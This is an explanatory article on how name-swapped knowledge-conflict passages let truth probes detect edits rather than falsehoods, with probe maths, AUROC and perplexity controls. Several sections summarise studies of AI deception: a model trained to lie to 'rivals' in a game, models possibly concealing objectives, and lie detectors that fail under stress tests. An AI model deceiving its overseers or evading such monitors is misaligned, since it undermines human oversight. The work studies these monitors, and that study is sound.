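# How entity-swap artifacts let truth probes detect edited passages instead of false ones

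## Knowledge-conflict passages and the probes trained on them

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a text is true, or whether the model represents it as true. To train and test one, researchers need true and false texts on the same subjects. An easy way to make the false texts is to replace a correct name, date or place in a true passage with a wrong one. But the swap also changes the passage in other ways, and a probe may respond to those changes instead of to the falsehood.

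As training adjusts a language model's numerical parameters to make it better at predicting text, the model learns facts that it can later state without being given a document. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, contrast it with contextual knowledge, which the model gets from a passage in its input. A knowledge conflict arises when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and such a passage is a knowledge-conflict passage.

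### Why researchers contradict a model on purpose

Many systems look up documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. If the document and the model's memory agree, a right answer doesn't show which one it came from. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) bases a dataset on the idea that only a contradiction separates a model that follows the text from one that happens to agree with it.

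Longpre and colleagues used conflicts this way. They trained T5, a text-generating model, on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and kept the cases it answered correctly from the unaltered passage. When they altered the passage, the model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and on some test sets it gave the old answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news stories gave the old answer in up to 75% of cases.

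Later studies disagree about how general this is. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), lists studies in which models rely on memory, studies in which they follow the passage, and one that found both, depending on the other evidence in the prompt. The form of the passage also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, in tests on 31 models, replacing a bare counterfactual statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the probability of the passage's answer in every model, by a median of 0.19.

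Other researchers are less interested in the model's answer than in what happens inside the model as it reads. Models sometimes produce statements that they apparently know to be false, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for ways to tell from a model's internal state whether it believes a statement. The motive is partly safety. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that a model might conceal objectives that diverge from its user's. If it did, monitoring its outputs might not be enough. Knowledge-conflict passages look well suited to this work because the experimenter knows which claim is false and has reason to think the model could recognize it as false.

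### Entity substitution, step by step

Longpre and colleagues generate knowledge-conflict passages with a program instead of writing them by hand. The program takes a question *q*, its correct answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. It produces (*q*, *a′*, *c′*), where *a′* is a new answer and *c′* is a passage that matches it.

1. Find the questions whose answer is a named entity. The software library spaCy picks out the names and links each one to its entry in Wikidata, a public database.
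2. Tag the answer with one of five types: person, date, number, organization or location. Discard the question if none of them fits.
3. Draw a substitute *a′* according to a chosen policy.
4. Replace every mention of *a* in the passage with *a′*, and record *a′* as the correct answer.

The new answer is "correct" only in that the new passage supports it. That standard suits the original purpose, which was to test whether a model uses the passage it is given. For a truth probe, however, the new answer counts as false.

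Longpre and colleagues illustrate the policies with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" The accompanying passage describes the gates in popular culture as large gates in the clouds, gold, white or wrought iron, guarded by Saint Peter, who is described in a parenthesis after his name as the keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". The answer is Saint Peter, of type person, and the passage is true as a report of popular culture. Each of the four policies replaces "Saint Peter" with someone or something else.

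| Policy | Where the substitute comes from | New guard of the gates | Passage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A random answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant, a fashion designer | False |
| Type-swap | A random answer of a different type from the same question set | The United Nations | False |
| Popularity | A random Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of popularity | John Wayne, a film actor | False |
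| Alias | Another name for the same entity, from Wikidata | Simon Peter | Still true |

Everything else in the passage stays as it was, including the parenthesis about the keys.

The substitution policies serve different purposes, and corpus substitution is the simplest. The popularity policy, which measures fame by monthly Wikipedia page views, lets the experimenter check whether a model departs from its memorized answer more readily when the substitute is famous than when it is obscure. Type-swap substitution deliberately produces nonsense to test how a model handles it, and human graders judged few of its sentences grammatical. Alias substitution changes the wording but not the facts, so it creates no real conflict and can serve as a control.

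The method is still in use. Ju and colleagues applied a version of it to two other question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and obtained 99,094 altered passages. They sorted entities into eight types instead of five and drew substitutes from a bank of 76,953 names. They also added safeguards, such as requiring that the new name be between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the old one and not already occur in the passage. About 57% of the questions remained. Most of the others were dropped at the first step because the answer was a descriptive phrase, a common noun or a yes or no, and the software found no entity to swap. Conflict passages of this kind therefore cover only questions whose answers are names, dates and numbers.

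A swapped passage creates a knowledge conflict only for a model that has learned the fact it contradicts. If a model never learned who stands at the gates of heaven, a passage that names Mary Quant doesn't conflict with its knowledge. Careful experimenters therefore first test the model on the question without the passage, in a closed-book test, to establish what it has learned. Tyagi and Heimersheim apply a similar filter in their probing work on spam and honesty. They keep only the items the model answers correctly, reasoning that a probe should detect a property of the model and not the accuracy of its facts.

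### What a linear probe computes

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the network update. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes one such list, the vector **h**, multiplies every number in it by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

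*p*(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **w** is the vector of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and −1 and *b* = 0. The total would be 1 + 1 = 2, and the probability would be σ(2), or about 0.88.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form without *b*, after subtracting the average training activation from **h**. They call **w** the truth direction, since the probe's output rises as an activation moves along it. They read **h** at the final token because it is the only position in such a model that can draw on the whole text. One alternative is to average the activations over all tokens.

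To train the probe, the experimenter supplies activations labeled 1 for true and 0 for false, and a standard fitting procedure (logistic regression) adjusts **w** until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. Marks and Tegmark describe a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which needs no fitting. It sets **w** to the average activation of the true examples minus the average activation of the false ones. Only the labels carry information about which examples are true, so **w** also includes any other average difference between the two groups' activations.

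According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell applied probing to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. Probes can be very accurate on short factual sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and separates unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark took this to suggest that such probes may be identifying "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

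Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between a model's truth directions for statements read with and without an accompanying passage. On their synthetic question set, the angle was consistently larger when the passage contradicted the model's parametric knowledge than when it agreed. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, so length may account for some of the difference.

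### From pairs of passages to a probing dataset

Marks and Tegmark built many of their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", each of which can produce both true and false sentences. Entity substitution instead uses whole passages of real prose, each in an original version labeled true and a swapped version labeled false. For example, a passage that puts Saint Peter at the gates is labeled 1, and the version that replaces him with Mary Quant is labeled 0. Replacing him with Simon Peter would not make the passage false, because they are the same man. The experimenter runs both versions through the model, stores the activations from a chosen layer and token, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest.

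Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, ran an experiment very close to this one. They gave Llama3-8B questions from NQSwap, a set of swapped passages that goes back to Longpre and colleagues. Each question came with a passage that either supported the model's remembered answer or contradicted it. At every layer, they trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds of input apart from the activations at the last position before the answer. Accuracy was no better than guessing in the early layers, rose to about 90% around the 14th layer, and then fell slightly. A companion paper by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, found the same rise toward the middle layers in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B.

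The labels in these experiments were "conflict" and "no conflict", and the experimenters concluded that the model registers the conflict internally. Had the labels been "false" and "true", the fitting procedure would have produced the same probe, up to a change of sign, with the same accuracy, because it uses the labels only as zeros and ones, and the experimenter decides what those stand for.

Accuracy depends on where one draws the line between a "true" score and a "false" one. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no such line. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example (here an original passage) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (a swapped passage):

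AUROC = (number of positive–negative pairs in the right order) / (number of positive–negative pairs)

A tied pair counts as half in the AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three original passages the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two swapped passages 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs, only the 0.4 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the groups well but in reverse order. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, some early layers gave an AUROC of about 0.

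In a dataset of original and swapped passages, the substitution program has edited all of the false passages and none of the true ones. A high AUROC is therefore as likely to come from an edit detector as from a truth probe. An edit detector is a probe whose score depends on whether the text was edited, regardless of its truth. It can rely on substitution artifacts, which are any properties other than falsehood that the swap gives to a passage. These artifacts fall into four families: improbable names, entities of the wrong type, broken grammar and other lapses in fluency, and clashes between the new entity and the rest of the passage.

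## Why high accuracy cannot tell a truth probe from an edit detector

A researcher who wants a truth probe and one who wants an edit detector would train the same probe on standard pairs of original and swapped passages. The probe's accuracy measures how well it separates the two groups, but doesn't show which difference between them it relies on.

### One list of labels

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimize a loss, which adds up a penalty for each training passage:

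loss = −Σ [ *yᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*) ]

Here *yᵢ* is the label of passage *i*, either 1 or 0, and *pᵢ* is the probe's output for that passage. The penalty is close to zero when the output is near the label, and it grows without limit as the output approaches the opposite value. Experimenters usually add a term that discourages large weights, but this term does not depend on the labels.

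In this procedure, only the labels can depend on what the probe is meant to detect. Each original is labeled 1 and each swapped passage 0 whether 1 means "true" or "unedited", so the loss and the weights that minimize it are the same in both cases.

Statisticians who design experiments call this problem confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes it as losing the ability to estimate one effect separately from another. Engineers sometimes accept that loss on purpose, because varying two factors together saves test runs. In entity substitution, the loss is a side effect, because the program edits passages only to make them false.

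### What the pairs determine

Some algebra shows how much the pairs leave open. Let the score be the probe's total before the formula squeezes it into a probability, so that a high score means "true". Suppose that editing and falsehood each shift the score by a fixed amount on average:

score = baseline + *a* · edited + *b* · false

The variables "edited" and "false" are each 1 or 0. The number *a* is the effect of editing a passage without changing its truth, and *b* is the effect of making it false without editing it. (This *b* is not the constant in the probe's formula.) A pure truth probe has *a* = 0, and a pure edit detector has *b* = 0.

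An original passage scores the baseline on average, and a swapped passage scores baseline + *a* + *b*. The difference is *a* + *b*. However many pairs the experimenter collects, they all give this one equation for two unknowns. Suppose the originals average 2 and the swapped passages average −2, so that *a* + *b* = −4. All four of these probes fit:

| Probe | *a* | *b* | Original | Swapped | Edited but true | Unedited but false |
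|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | 0 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Edit detector | −4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Even mixture | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit detector that slightly favors falsehoods | −5 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |

The probes differ only in the last two columns. The passage that calls Saint Peter "Simon Peter" belongs under "edited but true", and a passage whose author made a mistake belongs under "unedited but false". Standard pairs contain neither kind, so to tell the probes apart we need a crossed test set, with all four combinations of edited or unedited and true or false.

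In real scores, the effects of insertion and falsehood may not simply add. A name that is both inserted and false might lower the score by more than the two effects combined. That extra drop would be a third unknown, and the pairs would determine only the sum of all three.

The mass-mean probe gives some idea of which mixture to expect. Suppose editing moves the average activation by a vector **u** and falsehood moves it by a vector **v**. The probe's weights, the true average minus the false one, are then −(**u** + **v**). If **u** and **v** are at right angles, then *a* = −|**u**|² and *b* = −|**v**|², so each effect counts by the square of its size. If editing moves the activations three times as far as falsehood does, it accounts for nine-tenths of the separation. Logistic regression also depends on how noisy each direction is, so its mixture may differ, but nothing in its labels favors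 falsehood either.

A similar mixture occurs in real activations. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model's own answer is correct. A model usually endorses its correct answers when asked whether they are right. Lu compared the average activation for correct, endorsed answers with that for wrong, rejected ones, and showed that the difference is exactly the sum of a correctness part and a self-judgement part.

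Unlike "edited" and "false" in standard pairs, Lu's two labels, correctness and the model's self-judgement, sometimes disagree, so Lu could test which one a direction mainly follows. The tests covered four models of up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and questions about films. A direction that tracked correctness would score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. The usual direction often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. Even a mass-mean direction built from correctness labels alone followed the model's self-judgement in all eight comparisons where it was trained on one subject and tested on the other. Lu kept only confident self-judgements and questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so the results don't show how common such disagreements are in ordinary use.

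### Why more test pairs do not help

Testing a probe on held-out data shows whether it has just memorized the training examples. But each held-out pair again consists of an unedited true passage and an edited false one, so the test measures *a* + *b* again. A larger test set only makes the estimate of that sum more precise. Falsehood and editing remain just as closely tied if researchers repeat the training from different random starting points or keep all passages about one question on the same side of the split.

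A few swaps accidentally leave the sentence true. If a program replaces one actor in a film's cast with another, for example, the new actor may also have appeared in the film. The program doesn't check for this and labels the passage false anyway. The experimenter then counts a truth probe's high score as an error and an edit detector's low score as correct.

### Perfect aliasing in a game of deception

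Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two candidate labels on the training data "perfect aliasing" and shows how badly it can mislead. The experiments use a game. A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. To play well, the model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so neither letter always means 1.

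Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer a good player would give. The two are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. A probe trained only on ally trials could therefore be detecting either the truth or the prescribed answer, and we cannot tell which from its training data.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for playing well until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu trained probes on ally trials to predict the true bit from the model's final layer and tested them on about 150 held-out rival trials. Their AUROC averaged 0.006 over three separately trained copies of the model, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

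Taken alone, the 0.006 might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. But an AUROC near 0 means that the probe sorts the trials almost perfectly in reverse, and a short proof shows what else that implies. The two labels match on ally trials, so training on either one produces the same probe and the same scores. Now take any two rival trials, one with true bit 1 and the other with true bit 0. As a truth probe, the probe has them in the right order if the trial with bit 1 scores higher. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it has them in the right order if the trial with bit 0 scores higher, since there the prescribed answer is 1. Every pair that counts as right under one label counts as wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both. Hence:

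AUROC for the prescribed answer + AUROC for the truth = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because the two scores sum to 1. Jayabahu checked this sum in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the largest deviation was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Jayabahu notes that the check tests only the code, because the result follows from the labels.

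The identity does not predict which of the two AUROCs will be high. Some other models in the study learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit. In two of them, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The layer also matters. Where the probes were reversed at the final layer, those trained at some earlier layers scored 1.000.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows that probes with perfect held-out accuracy can perform very differently on other trials. It used Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals but had no reward training. One probe was trained on ally trials under one wording of the instructions, and another was carried over from a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

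The improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 shows that a linear probe can recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed training included rival trials labeled with the truth, but it also used about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for training on ally trials alone. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples.

The prompt also states the bit outright, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. On Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, mixed-trained probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. A stated bit, by comparison, was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so it did not reproduce the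 main result.

Jayabahu's study concerns deception and contains no swapped passages, so its numbers can't be used to predict how a probe trained on swapped passages will behave. The argument about labels still applies. Ally trials correspond to standard pairs, where "true" and "unedited" always agree. Rival trials correspond to a test set containing only edited true passages and unedited false ones, where "true" and "unedited" are opposites. On such a set, the AUROCs for "true" and for "unedited" would also add up to 1 for any probe trained on standard pairs.

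Jayabahu also calculates how many items an experimenter needs to find 25 disagreements between labels that agree on most items. The experimenter needs 100 items at 75% agreement, 500 at 95%, and 2,500 at 99%. If the labels always agree (perfect aliasing), no number of items is enough. A dataset with only a few accidental exceptions would therefore have to be large, and someone would have to find the exceptions and correct their labels.

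### The conflict probe in Llama3-8B

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues has the same structure. Their probes detected knowledge conflict in Llama3-8B with about 90% accuracy. In NQSwap, the passages that contradict the model's remembered answer are the ones a program has edited, so "conflict" and "edited" label the same passages, and the 90% measures *a* + *b*.

Zhao and colleagues trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds, penalized large weights and made sure that no question appeared in both the training and test sets. These precautions make it unlikely that the result is a fluke or that the probe memorized particular questions, but they don't show whether the probe detects conflict or editing. The paper reports no text-only baseline, no comparison with perplexity and no test on passages edited without making them false.

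Accuracy rises from chance in the early layers to a peak at the 14th, with the signal appearing only from around the 8th. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain no information about the conflict. This pattern could be taken as an answer to the objection if a crude trace of editing should be visible from the start. A signal that appears only halfway through would then have to reflect something deeper, such as a comparison with the model's memory.

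That inference doesn't account for the probe's position. The probe is applied at the prompt's last token, which is the same whether or not the passage has been edited (in the companion paper's prompts, it is a colon). At the input to the first layer, the activation at that position represents only this token, so it is identical for both classes. It can change with the passage only through attention, which carries information from earlier positions in the text. Until attention brings in information that distinguishes the passages, every probe at that position will perform at chance, whether the passages differ in truth, style or anything else.

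Some artifacts may also take several layers to develop. To detect that Mary Quant is an unlikely guard for the gates of heaven, the model has to combine her name with the surrounding text, and later layers have to carry the result to the end of the prompt. A peak at layer 14 is compatible with both this process and a real comparison against memory. The chance accuracy is evidence against cues that the first few layers would pass straight to the final position. Probing the tokens of the swapped name would better show how early the passages begin to differ.

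Zhao and colleagues give stronger evidence in an appendix, where they repeat the experiment with Llama2-7B on two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA. A language model generated the passages in ConflictQA, so the conflicting ones are not altered copies of real text. The appendix describes the same pattern on ConflictQA, with a peak around layers 13 and 14, so that probe cannot be detecting a name swapped into an existing passage.

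This still doesn't settle what the NQSwap probe detects. The researchers trained a new probe for each dataset, and each could rely on a different cue. A passage written to support a wrong answer can also contain an improbable name, even if nobody edited it. The appendix plots the results as curves without giving numbers, and it reports no test of whether a probe trained on NQSwap works on ConflictQA. That test would be more informative, because a probe that relied on signs of substitution should do worse on passages without them.

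In their companion paper on steering, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's activations as well as reading them. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many simpler features, to find features linked to whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. To find them, they used only conflict passages and compared cases where the model followed the passage with cases where it didn't. All of these passages had been edited, so the features cannot simply mark the presence of an edit.

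On NQSwap, changing the features to steer Llama3-8B toward its memory raised the share of remembered answers from about 27% to 48%. Steering it toward the passage raised the share of passage-based answers from about 43% to 78%. This is good evidence that the features influence which source the model uses.

The researchers also applied their conflict probe to the altered activations. It performed worse when they steered the model toward memory and better when they steered it toward the passage. They interpret this as the conflict signal fading and growing. But they altered only the activations from conflict passages. Steering toward memory made these more like the activations from the original passages, and steering toward the passage made them less so. Any probe that separates the two groups could show the same changes in performance, including one that relies on substitution artifacts.

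### Finding truth without labels

Since the trouble comes from the labels, a method that uses none might seem to avoid it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced one called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-no question and forms two texts, *x*⁺ with the answer "Yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "No". It then looks for a probe *p* that minimizes the average over all pairs of

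[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Suppose each pair is an original passage and its swapped version. An edit detector gives the original 1 and the swapped passage 0, so the loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible value. A truth probe gives the same outputs, so it has the same loss. Real probes only approach this minimum because the squeezing function never quite reaches 0 or 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, for any yes-no feature of the questions, some probe that tracks it achieves the lowest loss. They add that training may not find that probe, and that a linear probe may not be able to express it.

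To reduce irrelevant differences, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the average for its slot (*x*⁺ or *x*⁻) before training. This removes the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No" but keeps the effect of truth, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. With standard pairs, the outcome depends on how the experimenter fills the slots. If all the originals go in one slot and all the swapped passages in the other, the subtraction removes the average effects of both editing and falsehood. If the experimenter assigns the slots at random, both effects remain. To remove only the effect of editing, the experimenter would have to put unedited passages in one slot and edited passages in the other, with true and false passages in each. Half the pairs would then have to consist of an unedited false passage and an edited true one.

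## Swapped-in names that were improbable from the start

Entity substitution usually replaces a name that is probable under the model with one that is improbable. A probe could therefore separate swapped passages from originals by how improbable each passage is, and it would look like a truth probe on any test made of such pairs.

### Surprisal and perplexity

As a language model reads, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

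surprisal = −log *p*(token | preceding text)

A token that the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and less probable tokens have higher surprisals. A name's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

Suppose that after the words "guarded by" in the passage about the gates of heaven, the model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.2 and then "Peter" 0.8. (All probabilities for this passage are invented.) The whole name has a probability of 0.16 and a surprisal of −ln 0.16, or about 1.8. Suppose the model also gives "Mary" 0.01 and then "Quant" 0.00001. "Mary Quant" then has a probability of one in ten million and a surprisal of about 16.1.

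Perplexity summarizes a whole text. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp( (1/*N*) Σ surprisal of token *i* )

Suppose the passage has 40 tokens, and the 38 outside the name have a surprisal of 2 each in both versions. The original's perplexity is then exp(77.8/40), or 7.0, and the swapped version's is exp(92.1/40), or 10.0. If the passage had 400 tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity only from 7.3 to 7.6. Two long passages can therefore have nearly equal perplexity even if one contains a very improbable name.

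Perplexity also reflects how familiar a text is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities OLMo models gave to statements were highly correlated with how often the statements' word sequences appeared in the models' public training data.

### Why a substitute is improbable

A substitute can be improbable because the name is rare everywhere, because it is rare in this kind of sentence, or because the model knows the right answer. To separate these, let *f* be the name's share of all mentions of people in ordinary text. Let *g* be the probability from a model that understands the sentence but never learned who guards the gates, and let *p* be the probability from the model under study. Then

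surprisal = −ln *f* + ln(*f*/*g*) + ln(*g*/*p*)

The equation always holds, because *f* and *g* cancel. Its terms measure how rare a name is in general, how poorly it fits the sentence, and how much knowing the answer changes its probability. The table applies the equation to several names, under the assumption that learning the fact makes every wrong name 20 times less probable. One of the names is Dajana Eitberger, a luge racer on Longpre and colleagues' list of possible substitutes.

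| Name | General rarity | Poor fit | Knowing the answer | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Peter | 9.2 | −5.3 | −2.1 | 1.8 |
| Saint Paul | 9.2 | −5.3 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| John Wayne | 9.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 16.1 |
| Mary Quant | 11.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 16.1 |
| Dajana Eitberger | 18.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 23.0 |

Mary Quant's surprisal is 14.3 higher than Saint Peter's. Knowing the answer accounts for 5.1 of that difference. The other 9.2 would remain even if the model had learned nothing about who guards the gates, so a probe that used it would detect edits rather than false statements. Saint Paul differs from Saint Peter only in the column for knowing the answer, so he is a much better substitute for testing a truth probe.

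An improbable name can still be correct. "Simon Peter" is a less common name for Saint Peter, so it probably has higher surprisal in this passage, but the passage is still true.

How much rarer the substitutes are, in general, than the original names depends on how the program draws them. If it draws from a list that contains each name once, common answers will appear more often in the original passages than in the swapped ones. Marks and Tegmark avoided this in their statements about cities. They drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, would not be mostly true. Longpre and colleagues' popularity policy can also keep fame roughly constant, but neither method checks whether the substitute fits the sentence.

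### Activations carry this information

A probe can use surprisal only if the activations contain it. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They used a model's activations to predict a sentence's average log probability per token (the negative log of its perplexity) with ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. They trained the regression on sentences from newspapers and books and tested it on three grammar benchmarks.

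The table gives *R*², the share of the variation that the formula predicts. One version used only the activation at the last token, which many truth probes also use. The other predicted the running average at every token.

| Model | *R*², last token | *R*², every token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.56 |
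| OLMo-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 |

A linear probe at the end of a sentence can thus recover more than half of the variation in the sentence's probability. The test sentences were much shorter than a typical swapped passage, and one improbable name has less effect on the average in a long text. The result shows that this information is available to truth probes, but not that they use it.

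A swap can also make the model less sure of its answer to the question. Longpre and colleagues compared T5's confidence before and after the swap on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. If swaps had no effect, the model would be more confident on the original about half the time. On Natural Questions, it was more confident on the original for 74.2% of training questions, 74.4% of test questions whose answers also occurred in training, and 64.1% of test questions whose answers did not. Part of the difference in confidence may come from selecting questions that T5 had answered correctly, because a model tends to be more confident when it is right.

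How often the model had been more confident on the original also depended on what it answered after the swap. This was true in 84% to 87% of cases when it gave neither the old answer nor the new one, but in only 52% when it gave the new answer to a question whose old answer never occurred in training.

These percentages measure the model's confidence in its answer, not the surprisal of the passage, but probes can detect confidence in activations too. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of a question, before the model answers, to predict how strongly the model's probability would concentrate on a few answers. Across four models and three question sets, the probes correctly ranked pairs of questions by this concentration 63% to 78% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe also reads activations just before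 the answer, so it could partly be detecting a loss of confidence.

### Controls on short statements

Marks and Tegmark worried that their truth probes might only be separating probable from improbable text, so they built two controls. One is "likely", a dataset of 10,000 texts. LLaMA-13B generated up to 100 tokens of free text for each, and they then added either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The texts are not factual claims, so a probe that separates the two kinds detects probability rather than truth.

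The other control is negation. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
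| Spanish words and their translations | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 |

Probes trained on "likely" classified some datasets accurately, such as the Spanish translations, where true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones. They did worse than chance on others, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on the city statements and their negations classified the negated Spanish statements with an accuracy of 0.96 for the 13B model and 0.99 for the 70B model (*How High Is 0.6?*, 2026). A probe that followed probability would have been wrong on most of those statements.

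*How High Is 0.6?* also tested a classifier that uses only the wording, which scored about 0.5 on the same test. This makes it unlikely that certain words occur more often in true statements. It doesn't rule out surprisal, because a classifier that counts words and short phrases can't measure which country is most probable under a model after "Paris is in".

One of Marks and Tegmark's results fits this pattern less well. They added each probe's direction to a model's activations while the model labeled Spanish translations true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the mass-mean direction from "likely" scored 0.68, close to the 0.81 for the direction from cities and their negations. The two directions scored 0.27 and 0.95 at making true statements look false. Marks and Tegmark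 suggest that the "likely" direction works as well as it does because truth and probability are closely correlated for these translations.

Together, the controls show that LLaMA-2's activations contain information about the truth of short statements beyond their probability, and that a linear probe can find it when the training data include negated statements, for which truth and probability diverge. Standard pairs of original and swapped passages have no counterpart to these negated statements, because the true version is nearly always more probable. The "likely" texts also imitate swapped passages poorly, because their odd token comes at the very end, whereas a swapped name often comes in the middle and may occur several times.

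A newer version of the likelihood test shows how much the training data matter. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt with a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples of questions answered falsely. This prompt made a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. They then tested whether existing linear probes still scored the true answers higher.

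Two probes trained on true and false statements and their negations had AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00. A probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" also reached 1.00. Six others scored between 0.40 and 0.79. The lowest was trained on true statements that the model was told to make either honestly or dishonestly. Reliance on likelihood may not explain all the low scores, since the unusual prompt may have affected some probes in other ways. A high score also doesn't prove that a probe detects truth. The two probes trained with negations scored only 0.07 and 0.11 on another test, in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it.

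### Matching false statements to true ones on perplexity

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* by changing the false statements. They criticize the True-False dataset, which Azaria and Mitchell used for their truthfulness probes, because most of its false statements come from random substitution with little regard for plausibility, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject such a sentence because it is unlike anything the model would write.

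Their replacement procedure starts from a true statement built from a template, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta". It uses the model under study to choose the false one:

1. Put every other value from the dataset into the template, and compute the perplexity of each resulting sentence.
2. Drop the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. Servedio and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model knows the fact.
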